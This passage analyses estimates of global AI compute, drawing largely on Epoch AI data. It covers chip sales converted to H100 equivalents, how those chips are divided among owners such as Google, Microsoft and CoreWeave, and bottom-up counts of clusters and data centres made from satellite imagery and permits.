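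The 537,000 B300s in the table, for example, each have 288 gigabytes of HBM, so at about $15 a gigabyte they needed $2.3 billion of memory. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its component data puts the world HBM market at $9.5 billion in that quarter, so the count is at least physically possible. Epoch AI's full calculation also adds memory lost in failed packages. Because chips are packaged about eight weeks before they are sold, it assigns two thirds of the memory to the previous quarter.

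Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD used about 90 per cent of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and 87 per cent of TSMC's capacity for CoWoS packaging. In its simulations, the four companies' estimated needs exceeded the year's memory supply about 5 per cent of the time and almost never exceeded the packaging supply. If the figures for memory supply and memory per chip are right, the companies could have made at most about 11 per cent more chips than estimated before the memory ran out.

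The check is less effective at catching overcounting, but it still helps. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes all three memory makers as effectively sold out, so if the four designers had made far fewer chips than estimated, some other buyer would have had to take a lot of memory. Advanced processor wafers are a much less useful check because the four designers used only about a tenth of the supply, and even a chip count twice too high would fit within it.

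In the last quarter of 2024, the four designers did not account for 36 per cent of the HBM supply, worth about $2.65 billion. Chinese companies were reportedly stockpiling memory before US export controls took effect at the end of December. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung exported 7 million stacks to them that month alone, which Epoch AI values at $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion. The component data showed demand that a count of American chips would have missed.

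The component check isn't fully independent because it uses chip counts from the sales dataset. Other analysts' estimates provide some further support. Epoch AI's sales estimates imply that TPUs used 81,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025. Global Semi Research estimated about 80,000, while JP Morgan estimated 96,000 for Broadcom, a figure that may include chips for Meta.

### The total and its growth

By the end of 2025, the designers in the dataset had sold about 20 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave a lower figure of more than 15 million, before complete sales data for the last quarter were available. Cumulative sales were about 12 million H100e in mid-2025. Epoch AI found 2.6-fold growth over the following year, which implies a total of roughly 31 million by mid-2026.

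Growth in this stock of chips is different from growth in new sales. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, from about 7 million H100e to 20 million. The roughly 13 million added that year were 2.7 times the additions in 2024. If the industry had sold another 13 million in 2026, new sales would not have grown, but the stock would still have grown by about two thirds.

Epoch AI's widely quoted growth rate of 3.3 times a year since 2022 (90% confidence interval, 2.7 to 4.1) was fitted to quarterly sales, although it appears under a description of total computing capacity. It also includes the surge of 2023, when the amount added each quarter was growing roughly sixfold a year. Since 2024 the rate has been about 2.5 times a year, according to Epoch AI, so new sales double every nine months. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may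 only reflect a pause between chip generations. Nvidia had not yet recorded any revenue from its next generation, Rubin, in the fiscal quarter that ended in July 2026.

A company's share of world compute falls if its stock grows more slowly than the world total. The total tripled in 2025, so a company that doubled its compute lost a third of its share.

### What the total leaves out

Epoch AI doesn't count several smaller chip designers, including Meta, Microsoft, Intel and start-ups such as Cerebras. It thinks that together they have made less than 10 per cent of the world's AI compute. Meta says it has deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own chips, but most are probably old models with a small fraction of an H100's speed. Intel hoped to sell 200,000 to 250,000 of its Gaudi 3 chips in 2025, each roughly equal to an H100 by its specifications. Even if it had succeeded, which Epoch AI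 doubts, the world total would have risen by only about 1 per cent.

The dataset also leaves out older chips, since it starts in 2022 for Nvidia, late 2022 for Google and 2024 for the others. On the other hand, it never removes chips that have broken or been retired, although Epoch AI thinks they typically last three to six years. Counting retired chips makes little difference because sales have grown so fast. The chips from 2022 add up to about 280,000 H100e, so removing them all would reduce the total at the end of 2025 by 1.4 per cent.

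Chips that a designer has made but not sold don't count either. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, equal to 3.5 per cent of cumulative sales. Nvidia also wrote off $1.9 billion of H20s after the United States restricted their export in April 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the write-off covered 600,000 to 700,000 chips, but the H20 is so slow that they equal only about 100,000 H100e.

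### Sold chips and running chips

Estimating chips in use from chips sold requires a larger adjustment, because buyers have to install chips before using them. In May 2025 CoreWeave said installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut the time to weeks. Nvidia often books its sales at the server-assembly stage, so the full delay from sale to use is longer than the installation time.

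Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates operational compute as cumulative chip sales up to an earlier date, to allow for the delay between sale and use. With a one-quarter delay, the compute running at the end of 2025 equals everything sold by the end of September, about 16 million H100e. With a two-quarter delay, it is about 12 million. A given delay changes the estimate more when sales are growing faster.

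The delay greatly affects the share of any company or country whose running compute is known from other evidence. For example, OpenAI disclosed the power capacity of its data centres at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100e.

| World total at the end of 2025 | OpenAI's 1.7 million H100e as a share |
|---|---|
| 20 million H100e sold | 8.5% |
| 16 million running (one-quarter delay) | 10.6% |
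| 12 million running (two-quarter delay) | 14.2% |

The first row understates OpenAI's share because it compares OpenAI's installed capacity with a total that includes chips not yet installed.

Google's share barely changes, because its compute is estimated from sales. Google had acquired about 5 million of the 20 million H100e sold, or 25 per cent. If every company takes a quarter to install its chips, Google had about 4 million of the 16 million running, which is also 25 per cent. Dividing Google's 5 million sold by the 12 million running would give 42 per cent, a meaningless figure because it counts Google's uninstalled chips and nobody else's.

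Google's share of operational compute would exceed its share of sales if it installed its chips faster than other companies. Suppose Google took one quarter to install its chips and everybody else took two, and Google's share of cumulative sales had been a steady 25 per cent. Google would then have 4 million H100e running and the others 9 million, giving Google 31 per cent of the world's operational compute.

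## Dividing the total among the companies that own the chips

Epoch AI's AI Chip Owners database divides the world total, about 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, among the companies that own the chips. Among custom chips, Epoch AI credits every TPU sold through 2025 to Google and every Trainium to Amazon, because it knows of no outside buyer who had received any by then. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because Nvidia has many customers and rarely names them. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) estimates that Nvidia's chips provided over 66 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, so the ownership estimates depend mainly on how Epoch AI splits Nvidia's sales.

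### Splitting Nvidia's sales

Nvidia occasionally tells investors how much of its data-centre revenue comes from its biggest buyers. Cloud service providers, which Epoch AI takes to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, accounted for roughly 45 per cent in the quarter that ended in July 2024 and about 50 per cent in three of the next four quarters. For the quarter that ended in January 2026, Nvidia attributed slightly over 50 per cent to "hyperscalers", a group that also includes Meta. The percentage barely changed even though the group was larger, so if Meta's share was about 12 per cent, the other four's combined share had fallen to around 40 per cent.

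Epoch AI assumes that the percentages include chips bought through server makers. This is reasonable because Nvidia sells so much of its hardware through intermediaries that hyperscalers' direct purchases alone could hardly make up half of its revenue.

Epoch AI then used analysts' estimates to split the hyperscalers' half among the companies. Bloomberg's analysts estimated each company's share of Nvidia's total revenue up to January 2025. The research firm Omdia estimated how many chips each company bought in 2024, from 485,000 for Microsoft to 125,000 for Oracle. To compare the two, Epoch AI scaled Omdia's counts so that the five companies together made up 45 per cent of Nvidia's revenue. It also converted shares of total revenue into shares of data-centre revenue, which made up about 88 per cent of the total in 2024. Hyperscalers presumably bought few gaming cards, so Microsoft's 19 per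 cent of total revenue becomes 19 ÷ 0.88, or between 21 and 22 per cent of data-centre revenue.

| Company | Bloomberg, share of total revenue | Omdia, share of total revenue | Epoch AI, share of data-centre revenue to 2024 | Epoch AI, share of data-centre revenue in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 19% | 18% | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 9.3% | 8.4% | 11% | 13% |
| Amazon | 7.5% | 7.4% | 8% | 9% |
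| Google | 5.6% | 6.3% | 8% | 9% |
| Oracle | no estimate | 4.7% | 5% | 7–8% |

The last column is the most important but has the least evidence. Both analysts' estimates stop by early 2025, yet chips sold during 2025 make up about two thirds of the world's stock. For that year, Epoch AI chose shares that roughly fit Nvidia's disclosures and keep Microsoft, Meta and Oracle near a ratio of 3:2:1, in line with their capital spending. The analysts' shares for the four cloud companies came to less than 45 per cent of data-centre revenue, but Nvidia reported about 50 per cent, so Epoch AI raised the shares of Amazon, Google and Oracle. For the quarter ending in January 2026, it scaled down the shares of all five companies so that they totalled 53 per cent.

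Google's 9 per cent looks high, since the Bloomberg and Omdia figures in the table imply only 6 to 7 per cent of data-centre revenue. To support the higher estimate, Epoch AI cites a report that Google had ordered 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, worth about $15 billion, by August 2024, and an industry analyst's claim that Google has to buy Nvidia GPUs in bulk because it is short of TPUs. But customers cancelled or delayed some GB200 orders after the racks overheated. Google could also have bought less from Nvidia as TPU production grew, though Epoch AI thinks a share of 5 per cent or less is unlikely.

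The estimated split of AMD's sales among buyers relies on Omdia alone, which estimated that Meta bought about half of AMD's main AI chips in 2024, Microsoft 30 per cent and Oracle just over 10 per cent. Epoch AI suspects that these shares are too high, because two buyers rarely take 80 per cent of a product. It puts Meta's share in 2025 at between 30 and 60 per cent. AMD sells far fewer chips than Nvidia, so this uncertainty mostly affects Meta's total.

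### Checking the split against capital spending

Hyperscalers publish their capital expenditure (capex), the money they spend on buildings and equipment, but not how much of it goes on AI chips. The figures are most useful for Microsoft and Meta, which rely mainly on Nvidia. If Meta had stayed at 11 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, the share of its capex going to Nvidia would have fallen in 2025. That seems unlikely for a company whose capex was growing quickly, presumably because of AI, so Epoch AI raised its estimate to 13 per cent. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was roughly $200 billion in 2025, so 13 per cent is about $26 billion, or 36 per cent of Meta's $72 billion capex.

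A second calculation gives less support to the increase. Epoch AI also made a rough, direct model of how much each company could have spent on Nvidia equipment, given its capex, and got about 11 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for Meta and 18 per cent for Microsoft. Both figures are reassuringly close to the analysts' estimates, but the difference between 11 and 13 per cent for Meta is within the method's margin of error.

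Oracle's capex was about $35 billion in the year to November 2025, half of Meta's, which would suggest that Oracle accounted for about 6 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Epoch AI raised this estimate to between 7 and 8 per cent because Oracle leases its data centres, so nearly all of its capex goes on computing equipment. As a further check, the higher share implies that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100e from Nvidia in the first three quarters of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Oracle's largest site, at Abilene in Texas, had about 250,000 H100e by September. That would be about half of Oracle's purchases, which seems plausible because OpenAI uses the site and is Oracle's largest cloud customer.

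A press report on the same site shows why Epoch AI doesn't simply add up reported deals. The *Financial Times* reported that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 GB200 chips for Abilene, or $100,000 per chip. Racks of these chips typically cost less than $50,000 per chip, including networking, so the $40 billion probably covers other equipment or more chips.

Capex is a poor guide to how much Google and Amazon buy from Nvidia. Google spent about $90 billion in 2025, some $18 billion more than Meta. But its own TPU chips cost $12 billion to $13 billion, and the data centres to house them cost several times as much, so Google could have bought less from Nvidia than Meta did. Amazon's capex is the largest of all, but a good part of it pays for warehouses and other retail infrastructure.

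### Correcting for bulk discounts

A company with 21 per cent of Nvidia's revenue has more than 21 per cent of the chips if it pays less than other buyers. SemiAnalysis reports that hyperscalers pay 5 to 10 per cent less than neoclouds for Nvidia servers. Suppose that hyperscalers buy a fraction h of the chips, that everyone else pays a full price p, and that hyperscalers receive a discount d. Their price is then p(1 − d), and the average price across all buyers is:

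average price = h × p(1 − d) + (1 − h) × p = p(1 − h×d)

Dividing the average price by the hyperscalers' price gives the number of chips they get per dollar compared with the market average:

p(1 − h×d) ÷ p(1 − d) = (1 − h×d)/(1 − d)

If hyperscalers buy half the chips (h = 50 per cent) at a 5 per cent discount, the result is 0.975 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.03. At a 10 per cent discount, it is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06. Hyperscalers therefore get 3 to 6 per cent more chips per dollar than the average price would suggest. Nvidia discloses their share of revenue, whereas h is their share of chips, but correcting for this lowers the upper figure only from 1.056 to 1.053.

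In the third quarter of 2025, for example, Nvidia sold about 2.36 million H100e, excluding the H20s it made for China, which US hyperscalers don't need. Microsoft's 21 per cent share of revenue would correspond to 495,000 H100e at average prices. Multiplying by 1.04 for the discount raises this to 515,000. Adding one percentage point to Microsoft's revenue share would raise the estimate by about as much, and nobody outside the companies knows that share to within one point.

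### Turning CoreWeave's megawatts into chips

Epoch AI can estimate how many chips CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, owns without splitting Nvidia's revenue. CoreWeave is a listed company that does little except AI computing, and it disclosed its number of chips until the end of 2024. During 2025 its quarterly updates covered only its power capacity, so Epoch AI had to estimate the number of chips from megawatts.

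CoreWeave had 53,000 GPUs and 70 megawatts at the end of 2023, then 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts a year later. If it retired none of the older chips, it added 197,000 chips and 290 megawatts in 2024:

290 million watts ÷ 197,000 chips = 1,472 watts per chip

Nearly all of the new chips were H100s or H200s, which are rated at 700 watts. The remaining 772 of the 1,472 watts per chip go to other parts of the servers and to network equipment. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave reports IT power, meaning the electricity drawn by servers and network equipment without cooling. The specifications of an H100 server support that assumption, since they give a similar total of 1,454 watts per chip.

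By the end of 2025 CoreWeave had 850 megawatts, an increase of 490. The computing power this represents depends on which chips CoreWeave installed.

| If the 490 megawatts held only | IT power per chip | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s or H200s | 1,472 watts | 333,000 | 333,000 |
| B200s | 2,080 watts | 236,000 | 596,000 |
| B300s | 2,258 watts | 217,000 | 549,000 |
| Epoch AI's estimated mix | | 247,000 | 532,000 |

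Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave bought these chips in the same proportions as Nvidia's other customers outside China. It also assumes that CoreWeave installed chips one quarter after Nvidia sold them in early 2025, but only about five weeks after the sale by the end of the year. By then CoreWeave was adding so much capacity that storing a quarter's worth of chips would have tied up billions of dollars. Including chips from earlier years, Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave had deployed about 497,000 chips, or 781,000 H100e. Adding the chips that CoreWeave had bought but that did not yet have power brings the estimate of its total holdings to about 852,000 H100e.

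The 90% confidence interval for deployed compute, 758,000 to 805,000 H100e, is probably too narrow. It allows for errors in Nvidia's sales mix, the delay and the power per chip, but not for the possibility that CoreWeave chose a different mix from other buyers.

Epoch AI checks the estimate against CoreWeave's revenue. It assumes that older chips rent for $2 an hour and Blackwell chips for $3, and that customers pay for 80 per cent of the available hours. The 250,000 chips already in place at the start of 2025 would then have earned:

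250,000 × $2 × 8,760 hours × 0.8 = $3.5 billion

Adding the chips installed during the year brings estimated revenue to $4.93 billion, close to the actual $5.1 billion. But this comparison mostly checks the part of the estimate based on chips that CoreWeave had already disclosed. More than half of the new capacity arrived in the last quarter and had little time to earn revenue, so even a large error in counting those chips would barely change the estimate for the year.

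A second check uses computing power per megawatt. Epoch AI estimates that Abilene had about 864 H100e per megawatt of IT power in March 2026. At that ratio, CoreWeave's 850 megawatts would power 734,000 H100e, 6 per cent less than the main estimate. The two estimates aren't fully independent, because Epoch AI uses much the same method to estimate the power needs of Blackwell chips in both.

### Who owned what at the end of 2025

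The table gives the results for the end of 2025. Epoch AI had not yet finalised its data for the next quarter when it calculated the hyperscalers' combined share. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) reports similar totals for the five hyperscalers. The last row is what remains of the 20 million H100e after subtracting the other rows.

| Owner | H100e | Share of world total |
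|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | 25% |
| Microsoft | 3.4 million | 17% |
| Amazon | 2.5 million | 13% |
| Meta | 2.3 million | 11% |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | 5% |
| Chinese companies, excluding smuggled chips | just over 1 million | 5% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 4% |
| xAI | 0.55 million | 3% |
| Everyone else | about 3.3 million | 17% |

Google's lead comes from its TPUs, which Epoch AI estimates at almost 4 million H100e (90% confidence interval, 3.1 million to 4.5 million). Without them, Google would have just over 1 million H100e, about as much as Oracle. The other four hyperscalers got most of their compute from Nvidia. Epoch AI knows of no large purchases of AMD's AI chips by Amazon, so Network World must be mistaken in describing Amazon's compute as roughly half AMD and half Trainium.

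Epoch AI calculates that the five hyperscalers' combined share rose from 63 per cent in the first quarter of 2024 to 71 per cent at the end of 2025. Some of the rise may come from gaps in the early data, which leave out Google's older TPUs. Epoch AI originally reported a lower share, rising from about 60 per cent to about two thirds, because it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once under Oracle and once among the unidentified owners. This added about 1 million H100e to the world total. Epoch AI corrected the mistake on 15 April 2026, but articles written before then still give the lower shares.

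AI compute seems to be more concentrated than data centres in general. Network World cites an estimate by the market research firm Synergy Research Group that hyperscale operators have 48 per cent of the world's data-centre capacity, which is used for ordinary computing as well as AI.

xAI's figure doesn't use quite the same measure as the others. Epoch AI takes it mainly from the capacity running at xAI's two large data centres near Memphis, whereas it estimates the hyperscalers' holdings from sales, including chips still waiting for installation. The table therefore probably understates xAI's share.

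### The owners nobody has identified

The unidentified owners have roughly a sixth of the world's AI compute, mostly in Nvidia chips. Neoclouds may own the majority of it. Nvidia also uses the category "sovereign AI" for projects that governments outside the United States support, although companies own most of them. Nvidia attributed 15 per cent of its 2025 data-centre revenue to this category and named Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom as the main customer locations. It sold roughly 9 million H100e that year, about two thirds of the industry's total, so 15 per cent would be around 1.3 million. Many sovereign AI projects belong to neoclouds, so adding the two categories would count some chips twice.

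Other owners include research laboratories and companies that run their own models, such as Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100e of training capacity in September 2025. Smugglers have taken some of the unidentified chips to China, so the companies that bought them no longer have them. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute is 660,000 H100e, most of which seems to have passed through server makers and smaller Asian cloud companies.

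The unidentified group could conceivably include another very large owner. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is bigger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. If so, each of those 15 has less than 0.85 million H100e. CoreWeave has an interest in looking big, though, and the comparison leaves out Asia and the Middle East. Even if one company owned all 3.3 million H100e in the group, it would have slightly less than Microsoft and much less than Google.

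### What counts as owning a chip

Epoch AI assigns chips by control rather than legal title, so its figures leave out some outside claims on them. Outside investors own part of Colossus 2, one of xAI's data centres, but Epoch AI credits all of its chips to xAI. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a technology company may also own a cluster and pledge it as collateral for a loan. The company controls the chips while it makes its payments, but the lender could claim them if the company defaulted. Epoch AI therefore advises against using its figures to value a company's assets.

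Leases are easier to account for than joint ownership because they often cover only the building. At Abilene, Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own or partly own the site, but Oracle reportedly buys all the computing equipment, so Epoch AI credits the chips to Oracle. A data center's user can also change while its owner stays the same. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user.

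Crediting all TPUs to Google worked well until the end of 2025 but no longer does. SemiAnalysis reported that Google would start selling TPU systems to outside customers, including Meta and Anthropic, which wanted at least 1 million TPUs. Broadcom said that Anthropic had ordered $21 billion worth of TPUv7s, and Broadcom planned to supply Anthropic with 1 gigawatt of compute in 2026. Epoch AI assumes about 1,700 watts of IT power per chip, so 1 gigawatt would run nearly 600,000 TPUs, or about 1.4 million H100e. That is more compute than Oracle owned at the end of 2025. Crediting it to Google would overstate Google's holdings and leave out a large new owner.

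It is also unclear whether Anthropic will legally own all of these chips. CRN reports that Broadcom has brought in the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to finance compute for Anthropic and OpenAI, with a first $35 billion for the gigawatt that Anthropic is already installing. In MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Broadcom's chief executive describes an agreement to let Anthropic "access" another five gigawatts from 2027, which could mean buying, leasing or renting. If a company set up by the investors held the chips and leased them to Anthropic, a legal register would list that company as the owner, while a count based on control could reasonably assign them to Anthropic.

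### Which rankings hold up

The ranking of two companies can be reliable even if their confidence intervals overlap. Suppose Nvidia had sold between 11 million and 16 million H100e, and that Microsoft owned exactly 22 per cent of them and Meta exactly 16 per cent. Microsoft would have between 2.4 million and 3.5 million, and Meta between 1.8 million and 2.6 million. The two ranges overlap, but Microsoft has more than Meta whatever Nvidia's total is. The companies' shares are also linked, because Nvidia has disclosed the hyperscalers' combined share. If Microsoft bought more than Epoch AI estimates, another hyperscaler probably bought less.

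For the same reason, the finding that the five hyperscalers own a majority is more reliable than the estimate of any single company's share. Epoch AI estimates that the five own about 60 per cent of all Nvidia compute. If the true figure were 50 per cent, they would have about 1.3 million H100e less, and their share of the world total would fall from 71 to about 65 per cent.

Google's first place also looks secure, at least in H100e. Even on the pessimistic assumptions that its TPUs are at the bottom of Epoch AI's interval (3.1 million) and its share of Nvidia compute is only 5 per cent, Google would have more than 3.7 million H100e. Microsoft would need to have bought about 10 per cent more than estimated to match that.

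Microsoft is probably second. Using the capex model's 18 per cent for 2025 instead of 21 per cent would cut its total by about 0.3 million H100e, but it would still be well ahead of Amazon. If Epoch AI had kept its earlier estimate of 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, Amazon would have been much closer, with about 3.2 million H100e. An error that large is less likely now that Amazon has published its own figure.

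Amazon and Meta could almost as easily rank in the opposite order. Their totals are only about 0.2 million H100e apart, and changing Meta's share of Nvidia's 2025 sales by two percentage points would move Meta's total by nearly that much. Epoch AI also leaves out the chips that Meta designs for itself, so the real gap may be smaller.

Oracle's lead over CoreWeave is also uncertain. If Oracle accounted for 6 per cent of Nvidia's 2025 sales, as its capex alone suggests, its total would fall to around 0.9 million H100e, barely more than CoreWeave's 0.85 million.

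These rankings are for the end of 2025, and buyers have added much more compute since. Google probably still leads. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Broadcom shipped TPUs totaling about 3 million H100e in the second and third quarters of 2026. Even if Anthropic received its whole gigawatt from those shipments, up to 1.6 million H100e would remain for Google and any other TPU buyers. Google also continues to buy from Nvidia, so Microsoft would have had to add an exceptional amount of compute to catch up.

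## Counting clusters and data centres one by one

Sales figures show roughly how much compute a company has bought, but not where the chips are or whether they are running. To learn that, researchers have to find individual clusters and data centres, estimate what is in each one and add up the results. This bottom-up method records a location and a start date for every site, and usually an owner, but it misses any site the researchers haven't found.

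### The 2025 list of clusters

Pilz and colleagues' dataset covers clusters that started running between 2019 and early 2025. According to Epoch AI, which hosts the data, the researchers searched Google for terms such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster" and used the language model GPT-4o to extract every cluster named in the articles they found. They added entries from GPU rental marketplaces and from lists that rely on voluntary submissions, such as the Top500 ranking of supercomputers. They searched by hand for each candidate's chips, start date, owner and location, and graded how likely it was that the cluster existed roughly as described.

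A cluster qualified if it used AI chips, stood on a single campus and had at least 1 per cent of the performance of the world's leading cluster when it first ran. As clusters grew, this threshold rose from the equivalent of about 35 H100s at 16 bits in early 2019, when Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee led, to about 2,000 in March 2025, when Colossus led. The researchers found 501 clusters from this period and another 225 from before 2019. They calculated shares from the 470 that they were fairly sure had been in operation.

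In March 2025 the United States hosted about 75 per cent of the total performance and China about 15 per cent. Companies owned about 80 per cent, up from less than 40 per cent in 2019, while the share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60 to 15 per cent. The rest had mixed ownership.

The country shares are based on 16-bit speed. China's share is smaller when measured in H100e, probably because more of its chips lack a fast 8-bit mode. Pilz and colleagues count 850,000 H100e in the United States, 110,000 in China and 50,000 in the European Union. China has less than 11 per cent of this combined total, and adding other countries would lower its share further.

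### Whether the list represents the world

Although their list covers only 10 to 20 per cent of world capacity, Pilz and colleagues consider its distribution "broadly representative". Low coverage wouldn't matter if it were the same everywhere. With 15 per cent of the compute in every country on the list, each country's share would be correct. The errors come from differences in coverage, and a researcher who knew the coverage could correct for them:

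true share = (recorded compute ÷ coverage) ÷ (the sum of the same ratio for every country)

Suppose the researchers found 15 per cent of the compute in the United States and most other countries but only 7.5 per cent of China's. Recorded shares of 75, 15 and 10 per cent for the United States, China and everyone else would correspond to true shares of 65, 26 and 9 per cent.

Because the list is so incomplete, a single cluster can also change the result. Colossus alone supplied about a sixth of the recorded 16-bit performance. If the researchers missed a Chinese cluster of the same size, adding it would raise China's share from about 16 to 28 per cent.

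Coverage varied between owners. The list includes about half of Meta's AI supercomputer performance, none of Apple's and few of Google's TPUs, so Pilz and colleagues don't calculate shares for individual companies. Governments and universities tend to publicise their machines, while companies often keep theirs secret, so companies' true share was probably higher than 80 per cent. If the researchers were twice as likely to find a given amount of public compute as private compute, the true figure would be about 89 per cent. The shift from public to private ownership is therefore a safe conclusion, because correcting for this bias makes it larger.

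The country shares are less certain. Pilz and colleagues consider them fairly robust because they checked them against other data. But China's recorded share climbed to about 40 per cent at the start of 2022 before falling to 15 per cent, and they don't know whether the rise was real or came from gaps in the data. The list is good enough to show that the United States had several times as much AI compute as China, but not to determine whether China had 10 or 20 per cent of the world's total.

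Outsiders also can't check the Chinese entries. To protect its sources, Epoch AI removed the names and links from the public version and rounded the figures to one significant digit. A cluster of 14,900 chips becomes 10,000 and one of 15,100 becomes 20,000, so an entry can be wrong by about a third. These rounding errors partly cancel out over many clusters. The missing names matter more, because without them outsiders can't compare an entry with a press report or notice that the same cluster appears twice.

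### Stages and plans

A list of clusters can easily count the same chips twice, because companies build large clusters in stages. *Power & grid demand*, a web page that reproduces part of the cluster list, has one row for the second phase of Colossus, with 200,000 H100e, and another for the third phase, with about 276,000. The third phase includes the chips from the second, so adding the rows gives about 476,000 H100e, 73 per cent too many.

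Counting planned capacity can cause larger errors. In August 2026 the Chinese company Envision announced that it had completed the world's largest single-site AI computing facility, in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. China Daily's *World's largest AI computing facility completed in Inner Mongolia* (2026) reports that the campus can "support up to one million AI accelerators" and is designed to deliver one million petaflops, or 10²¹ operations a second. If those are 8-bit operations, the full design comes to about 505,000 H100e, roughly a third of what Epoch AI attributes to the largest American site. Both of Envision's figures describe what the site could hold, and the chips installed there may amount to far less.

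Pilz and colleagues' list records whether each cluster was planned, running or decommissioned, and the shares they calculated count only confirmed systems. But the list was compiled mainly from announcements, so its record of which clusters are running depends largely on somebody announcing that they have started up. Epoch AI last updated the list in March 2026 and has since marked it as deprecated, directing users to a newer database of data centres.

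### Estimating a data centre from the outside

The newer database relies less on what owners choose to publish. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that public listings of data centres vary in completeness and accuracy, and that satellite images offer an independent check on them.

Epoch AI learns of data centres from news reports, company announcements, social media and other databases, then looks for them in overhead images. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, for example, Epoch's researchers looked for freshly cleared land there and recognised buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. Three features distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse: large cooling units on the roof or beside the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation.

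The cooling units also indicate how much power the computers can use, because nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat. Epoch AI counts the units and their fans, estimates each unit's capacity from the specifications of similar products, and calculates:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, which the model converts to 210.5 megawatts of cooling. A permit for the building gives the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute. By industry convention, every three gallons a minute provide one "ton" of cooling, and a cooling-tower ton removes 4,396 watts of heat:

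144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts = 211.7 megawatts

The model's estimates aren't always that close. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the model's estimate was between 77 and 118 per cent of it, but Epoch AI had tuned the model partly on the same data. Epoch AI thinks 80 per cent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. When Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the model produced an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres show no obvious cooling equipment, so the model can't estimate their power, even though one can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips.

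Permits help fill such gaps. In the United States, a data centre normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel generators, and the application lists their number and size. Companies often install enough generators to run the whole site, but the largest AI data centres increasingly have fewer than that, so the permit can understate their power.

The next step is to convert electrical power into computing power. If the owner has disclosed its chips, Epoch AI multiplies their number by the computing power of each. SpaceX's stock-market filing describes the first cluster at Colossus 2, its newer site in Memphis, as about 110,000 GB200 processors with 210 megawatts of "compute power". Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* takes this to mean the power of the servers and multiplies it by 1.14 to add networks and storage, which gives 239 megawatts of IT power. At 2.53 H100e per chip, the cluster has about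 278,000 H100e. A satellite image from the month before the cluster started shows 121 chillers, enough to cool about 200 megawatts.

Most owners don't disclose so much, so Epoch AI assumes that a site contains whatever chips its owner was buying one quarter earlier, according to the ownership database. The bottom-up count therefore isn't fully independent of the sales-based one. If Epoch AI is wrong about which chips Microsoft buys, its estimates for Microsoft's data centres will repeat the mistake.

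### Huawei's campus at Horinger

Huawei's campus at Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, is secretive, but Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that it has 81,000 H100e and 170 megawatts of IT power.

Land clearing began in October 2023 in three zones. Epoch AI leaves out the northern zone because the buildings there lack the cooling capacity that AI work needs. It uses satellite images to judge whether buildings in the other two zones are running. Some images show colour fringes around the cooling tower fans, which appear when the fans are spinning because the satellite records different colours at slightly different moments. Water vapour above the towers and cars parked outside a building also suggest that it is running. On this evidence, the first building was running by June 2025, a second by May 2026 and a third by August. A fourth was due to start in December 2026 and would bring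 the site to 104,000 H100e.

Dividing 81,000 H100e by 170 megawatts gives 476 per megawatt. This figure is low partly because Epoch AI assumes some of the racks are empty. It multiplies each building's chip capacity by 76 per cent, the reported share of racks in use across the surrounding development zone, but doesn't seem to reduce the power to match. If the racks were full, the site would have about 107,000 H100e, or 627 per megawatt.

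The specifications of Huawei's Ascend 910C, one of the two chips Epoch AI thinks the site uses, give nearly the same number. The chip is rated at 700 watts, which Epoch AI multiplies by 1.74 to include the rest of the server and the network, for a total of 1,218 watts. One megawatt therefore runs 821 chips, which provide 632 H100e at 0.77 H100e each. The estimate of Horinger's compute thus depends heavily on an occupancy rate that describes a whole district and may not apply to Huawei's own buildings.

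Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, calculated that Horinger had about 7 per cent of the compute at Colossus 2. They described Horinger as one of the largest AI data centres in China, but Epoch AI has found a larger one, also in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* puts that campus at 123,000 H100e on 221 megawatts, with chips that "possibly" belong to ByteDance.

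### Stargate Abilene

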